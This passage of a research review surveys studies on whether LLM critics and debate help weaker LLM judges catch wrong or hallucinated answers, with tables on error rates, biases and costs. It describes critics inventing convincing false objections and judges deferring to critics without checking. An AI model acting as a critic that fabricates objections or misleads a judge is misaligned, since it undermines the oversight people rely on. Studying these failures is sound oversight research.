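Requiring both models to agree is as precise as checking but catches only a quarter as many errors, because the judge originally missed most of the errors the critic found. Accepting every objection catches one more error than checking but raises 12 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

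The last row assumes that the judge sorts objections with a d′ of about 2.2, much higher than its d′ of 0.97 on whole answers. If the judge were no better with objections than with answers, then in upholding 16 valid objections it would also uphold about 12 of the 16 invalid ones, and precision would fall to 57%. Checking therefore helps when an objection is easier to assess than the answer was. For example, "This journal does not exist" is easier to assess if the judge can look the journal up.

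### Human judges with one adviser or two

The idea of helping a judge with opposing arguments comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. Without help, these judges chose the wrong answer 40% of the time. The error rate fell to 22% when one LLM that had read the story argued for one of the answers, and to 12% when two LLMs argued for opposite answers.

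LLM judges improved too, from 54% correct with one adviser to 76% with two debaters. The researchers also made the advisers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing. This made an LLM judge more accurate when it heard two debaters but less accurate when it heard a lone adviser, so persuasive language seems less likely to mislead a judge when someone argues the other side.

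Part of the gain came from evidence, because the judges could not read the story but the debaters could quote from it, and software marked the genuine quotations. An LLM judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 76% for debate. The comparison with one adviser also makes debate look better than it should, because that adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A test of whether criticism itself helps would need to give the judge the same information as the critic, and not require anyone to argue for an answer they consider false.

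### Critics of programs and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) meets both conditions. It uses 976 competitive-programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Hidden tests check the programs, and a puzzle answer is correct only if it matches the target grid exactly.

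A stronger model wrote each answer and then reviewed it as the critic. A weaker model from the same family judged whether the answer was correct. The critic could agree with the answer, and its instructions for the programming problems warned that it would lose if it objected to a solution that the judge found correct. This made it milder than a critic whose only job is to find fault.

The table compares a judge that saw only the problem and the answer with the same judge after it also read one critique. The error figures are shares of all answers. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for identifying wrong answers and for identifying correct answers. The last column gives the paper's main comparison, between a full debate and a proposer that defends its own answer unopposed.

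| Critic and judge | Task | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Change in macro-F1 from one critique | Full debate against unopposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 17.0% → 7.9% | 4.7% → 3.4% | +18.5 points | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13.3% → 9.2% | 10.8% → 0.0% | +17.7 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 16.0% → 19.2% | 21.0% → 0.8% | +14.0 | +15.7 |
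| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 13.0% → 14.9% | 3.7% → 3.2% | −1.6 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | 11.3% → 11.1% | 13.8% → 11.4% | +2.3 | −0.2 |

The critique clearly helped the first three judges. The changes for the other two are small enough to be due to chance.

In the first row, the Qwen3.5-35B judge caught about 36% of the wrong answers on its own and about 70% with the critique. Its false-alarm rate fell slightly, from about 6% to 5%, so the critique made it better at telling wrong answers from right ones, not just more likely to flag answers as wrong.

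On the puzzles, most of the gain came from the judge accepting correct answers it would otherwise have rejected. Opus 4.5 accepted slightly more wrong answers after reading the critique. Elasky and colleagues conclude that critics mainly stop judges from endorsing wrong answers. This is true when the baseline is a judge that hears only a proposer defending its answer, but when the baseline is a judge that hears neither side, it is clearly true only of the larger Qwen pairing.

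Further rounds of argument made little difference. The three judges that benefited gave the same verdict after a full debate as after a single critique in 94% to 99% of cases. CourtEval's scores, by contrast, improved over several rounds.

#### When the critique helped

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a useful critique. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of summarizing it.

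One programming problem was to construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposed program treated any s from n upward as possible, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critique, the judge ran the program on the sample inputs and an easy extra case, and accepted it. After the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge worked through a new case with three nodes and a total of 3, which is impossible, and rejected the program.

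The gpt-oss judge behaved differently on another problem, where the program printed 4 for an input of 0 and the correct output was 1. The critic named this input but misstated the program's output. The judge replied with a table that included a special rule for 0, which the program did not have, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Transcripts suggest that this was typical. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checks in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. For the Qwen3-4B judge, the share fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. The three judges that benefited from a critic nearly always did their own checks. But Claude Opus labeled the transcripts, and no person has confirmed its labels.

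The experiment can't show whether both conditions are necessary, because whenever one was unmet, so was the other. The two critics that didn't help were no better than the unaided judges, so even a judge that checked every objection would have gained little from them. Five pairings are too few to treat the conditions as more than a plausible hypothesis.

The judges that benefited also ended up about as accurate as their critics, with macro-F1 scores within 3 points. For example, the larger Qwen critic endorsed wrong answers in 7.2% of all cases and rejected correct ones in 3.5%, while the judge's rates after reading its critiques were 7.9% and 3.4%. So although these judges did check, they did not separate valid objections from invalid ones well enough to beat the critic, and accepting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well.

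#### How much the comparison flatters the critic

For the larger Qwen pairing, Elasky and colleagues repeated the judging step with a stronger judge and with a simpler prompt. The original prompt had told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to do its own checks.

| Judge | Prompt | Macro-F1 alone | Macro-F1 with one critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.661 | 0.846 |
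| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.746 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.801 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.788 | 0.846 |

The result with a critique hardly changed, but the judge's result without one rose by up to 14 points. Nearly half of the original gain disappeared when the weaker judge received a simpler prompt, and about three quarters disappeared when the judge was as large as the critic. The remaining gain was still larger than chance would explain. A critic tested against a badly prompted judge will therefore look better than it is. A simpler prompt doesn't always help, since it made the gpt-oss judge worse.

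#### Invented objections and borrowed framing

Elasky and colleagues also counted the critics' own errors. Critics objected to correct answers in 0.8% to 1.7% of all cases on the puzzles and in 3.0% to 10.7% on the programs. Converted to the measures used in this report, the results are:

| Critic | Task | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 78% | 1% | 97% |
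| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 49% | 3% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programs | 73% | 5% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programs | 47% | 4% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 63% | 16% | 67% |

These critics invented far fewer errors than one might expect from CriticGPT, probably in part because they were free to agree. The puzzle figures are based on very few cases, since 0.8% is one answer and 1.7% is two. An objection also counts as valid here whenever the answer is wrong, even if the critic's reason is wrong.

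An invented objection can be convincing. One critic traced a correct program line by line but skipped a step that reduces a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same faulty calculation. A judge that doesn't run the program could easily believe the critic.

All five critics more often made the opposite mistake, endorsing a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of all cases. In 85% to 100% of the wrong endorsements reviewed, the critic had adopted the proposer's framing. For instance, it accepted the proposer's rule for a puzzle and checked whether the answer followed that rule, but not whether the rule fitted the examples. A critic of a factual answer could similarly check that a conclusion follows from a cited statistic, but not whether the statistic is real.

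#### From puzzles to factual prose

For puzzles and code, the puzzle's examples or the program's text contain everything needed to check an objection, and one counterexample is enough to prove it right. But an objection to a claim in factual prose usually can't be checked without a source.

Elasky and colleagues think critics invented more errors in programs because it is easier to make a false account of a program plausible than a false rule for a puzzle. If so, false objections to factual prose could be even more common, since "no record of this study exists" sounds plausible whether or not it is true, though the experiment doesn't test this.

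An earlier experiment by the same group shows that the measured effect of a debate also depends on whether the labels are correct. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced the increase to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and found at least one problem in 57% of the tasks. Some of the programs counted as wrongly accepted had followed the instructions.

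### When strictness lowers every score

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Consensus* that adding an adversary can make a judge's scores worse. Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback has the same main title but is a different paper. Six language models scored 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of English news articles on a scale of 1 to 5. In the main design, a strict judge and a lenient judge scored each text, read each other's scores and reasons, and revised their scores over four rounds. The final score was the average of the two judges' scores.

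The table gives averages over the six models. RMSE, the root-mean-square error, is a typical distance from the human score that counts large errors more heavily, so lower is better. The rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ordering of the texts matches people's.

| | Essays: mean score | Essays: RMSE | Essays: rank correlation | Summaries: mean score | Summaries: RMSE | Summaries: rank correlation |
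|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.49 | | | 4.29 | | |
| Single judge | 3.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 3.94 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 3.67 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 4.23 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Strict and lenient judges in debate | 2.90 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 3.83 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Two neutral judges in debate | 3.25 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 3.96 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

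The single judge matched people's marks better than either form of debate did on both measures. The lenient judge had a lower RMSE but ranked the texts less well. Its low RMSE may just reflect the high marks that people gave.

The debate between the strict and lenient judges lowered scores, and the strict judge had more influence. The average essay score after the debate was 2.90, below the midpoint of about 3.15 between the two judges' scores. The average summary score was 3.83, below the midpoint of 3.95.

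Song, Kim and colleagues report that the lenient instructions had only about a tenth of the effect of the strict ones, measuring both against the human average. Relative to the single judge, the effects were similar in size, with the lenient instructions raising the summary scores by 0.29 points and the strict ones lowering them by 0.26.

A developer can correct a uniform downward shift by adding a constant to every score. The loss in ranking is more serious because this correction can't repair it. Strictness doesn't explain the loss well, since the strict judge working alone ranked the texts almost as well as the single judge. The exchange between the judges seems to have harmed the ranking, at least for the essays, where two neutral judges also did worse than one.

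DEBATE and CourtEval reported better correlations with human ratings of summaries, so the results conflict. In those systems a separate scorer decides after hearing the criticism, whereas in the study by Song, Kim and colleagues the strict judge's score makes up half of the result. The models also differ. That study used GPT-4o-mini and open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and the effect varied between them. On the essays, debate cut GPT-4o-mini's rank correlation from 0.52 to 0.32 but barely changed Gemma3-27B's RMSE.

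The study gives reason for caution about letting a critic vote on overall quality. It is less relevant to a critic that checks claims, because no fact could settle a dispute over most of the study's criteria, such as the organization of an essay.

### When the grader decides whether criticism helped

Using an LLM to measure the benefit of a critic adds another judge that can be wrong. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) criticized models' answers to questions about cause and effect, let the models revise them, and counted how many answers became correct and how many became incorrect. Two LLMs graded the same responses.

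When GPT-4o graded the responses, criticism seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which corrected 30 more answers than it spoiled. When GPT-5.2 graded the same responses, Claude spoiled 11 more than it corrected, so the reversal came entirely from the grading. Two of the five models had the same classification under both graders, and the other three looked worse under GPT-5.2.

Chang and Geng assume that the stronger grader is more reliable, which is likely but not guaranteed. A safer test would use answers already known to be correct or incorrect, as Elasky and colleagues did. *RAudit* also measures how well models revise their own answers, as did the earlier experiment on feedback without the source. A judge that reads a critique may react differently because it has no answer of its own to keep or change.

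### Whether a fluent critique sways the judge

A critique is text from a language model, so its length, tone and confidence could sway the judge as an answer's can, and adding a critic might then replace one style bias with another.

Chang and Geng varied the tone of their criticism and got mixed results. On questions about cause and effect, authoritative criticism made GPT-3.5 abandon 14.8 percentage points more of its correct answers than polite criticism did, without correcting more of its wrong ones. But authoritative criticism worked better on arithmetic problems with a misleading hint from the user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 95.4% of the time before any criticism, 94.4% after polite criticism and 98.0% after authoritative criticism.

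A polite, plausible objection can also introduce a hallucinated claim into an answer that had none. In one case, Claude had correctly calculated that the fees on a house sale exceeded a budget by $9,500, but the user's hint said $11,403. When the critic suggested that a setup fee might be missing, Claude agreed and assumed one that the problem never mentioned.

None of these studies changed only the wording of a critique and measured the effect on a judge's verdict. A researcher could do this by writing both a plain and a polished version of each objection, valid or invalid, and counting how often the judge upheld each version. If polish made the judge uphold more invalid objections, the developer could require critics to use a fixed form that states only the claim, the fault and the evidence. Khan and colleagues took a similar, simple precaution by limiting the length of arguments, because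 LLM judges favored longer ones.

A developer could also try to filter out bad critiques by the critic's confidence. Language models assign a probability to each word or part of a word they write, and low probabilities can indicate a problem. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tested this on debates about student essay scores. One agent argued for a score and an auditor criticized the argument. GPT-5-mini then rated the reasoning of both and marked serious failures, such as made-up evidence.

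The probabilities predicted serious failures fairly well for the first agent (AUROC 0.804) but poorly for the auditor (0.634). Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers tried many ways of summarizing the probabilities and reported the strongest. Keramati and colleagues have so far tested only essays, with one model and one LLM judge, and plan to add factual questions. They did not measure whether the final scores improved. If the result holds for factual claims, a judge won't be able to rely much on a critic's confidence when deciding which of its objections to trust, and will have to check the evidence.

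### Shared blind spots

The rule that both models must flag an answer works as calculated only if their errors are unrelated. If the critic and the judge learned the same false claim, the critic won't object to it. If both wrongly believe a real study doesn't exist, the critic will object and the judge will uphold the objection. In the invented example, a judge that shared half of the critic's 16 mistakes would uphold 8 invalid objections instead of 4, and precision would fall from 80% to 67%.

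*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) reports signs of this among judges of debates between a user and an AI system. Leading LLMs often agreed strongly with one another, partly because some came from the same family, but their consensus did not reliably predict the official results. The gap was largest on the criterion closest to hallucination, the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of Quality, under which speakers should say only what they believe to be true and have evidence for.

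Using different models is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement. Song, Kim and colleagues gave the strict and lenient roles to different models, and none of the four combinations beat the best single judge. With a strict Qwen3.5-9B and a lenient Gemma3-27B, the RMSE on the essays was 1.14, compared with 0.53 for Gemma3-27B alone. Elasky and colleagues always used a critic and judge from the same family, so their experiment can't show whether a critic from another company would have found more.

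Models from different companies, with no shared training, can also make the same error. If the critic adopts the proposer's framing and the judge adopts the critic's, all three will agree even when the answer is wrong. Showing the critic the question and the source before the answer might prevent this, because it would have to work out its own answer first.

### A critic or more votes from the same judge

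Running a critic takes money and time that a developer could spend asking the primary judge again. A fair comparison would give both methods the same budget, but none of these studies compares a critic with extra votes from the same judge.

The costs in Elasky and colleagues' experiment show what such a comparison would involve. They don't include writing the original answer.

| Critic and judge | Judge alone, per answer | Judge with one critique | Three votes from the judge |
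|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | $0.016 | $0.021 | $0.048 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | $0.06 | $0.13 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | $0.43 | $0.76 | $1.29 |

The last column is three times the first. A single critique cost less than two extra votes in all three pairings, so a critic that matched a three-vote panel would be cheaper.

How much extra votes help depends on the voting rule and on how much the judge's verdicts vary. The invented judge catches 25% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If it voted three times independently, a majority rule would catch only about 16% of hallucinated answers, because at least two votes would have to flag the same answer. Flagging any answer that gets at least one vote against it would catch about 12 of the 20 hallucinated answers (58%), up from the judge's original 5, but would also wrongly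 flag about 11 of the 80 sound ones (14%). The judge that checks objections does better on both counts, with 16 catches and only 4 false alarms.

Repeated votes from one model are not independent. If the judge lacks the fact that would expose an error, it will probably miss the error every time, so extra votes will add little. A critic with a search tool helps most with consistent errors like these. Extra votes are most useful when the judge's errors vary from run to run. A developer could find out which kind of error is more common by running the judge twice on the same answers.

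The closest experiments don't clearly favor either critics or voting. Elasky and colleagues tested whether extra computation could explain their result by adding a second proposer that defended its own answer. This made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one, so more text alone is not enough. But they did not test the effect of adding a second vote this way. In *CLIN* (2026), a study of creativity in short Persian literary texts, Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude commented on one another's scores and could revise them. This worked about as well as a majority vote. However, creativity is a matter of taste, and the critics had no facts to check.

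A developer could instead spend the money on a better judge. For the larger Qwen pairing, the weaker judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.85 with a critique, while the critic's model reached 0.80 judging alone. But the critic's own verdicts, before the judge read them, work out to about 0.86, so a developer who had paid for the critic would have gained nothing in this case by also paying for the judge.
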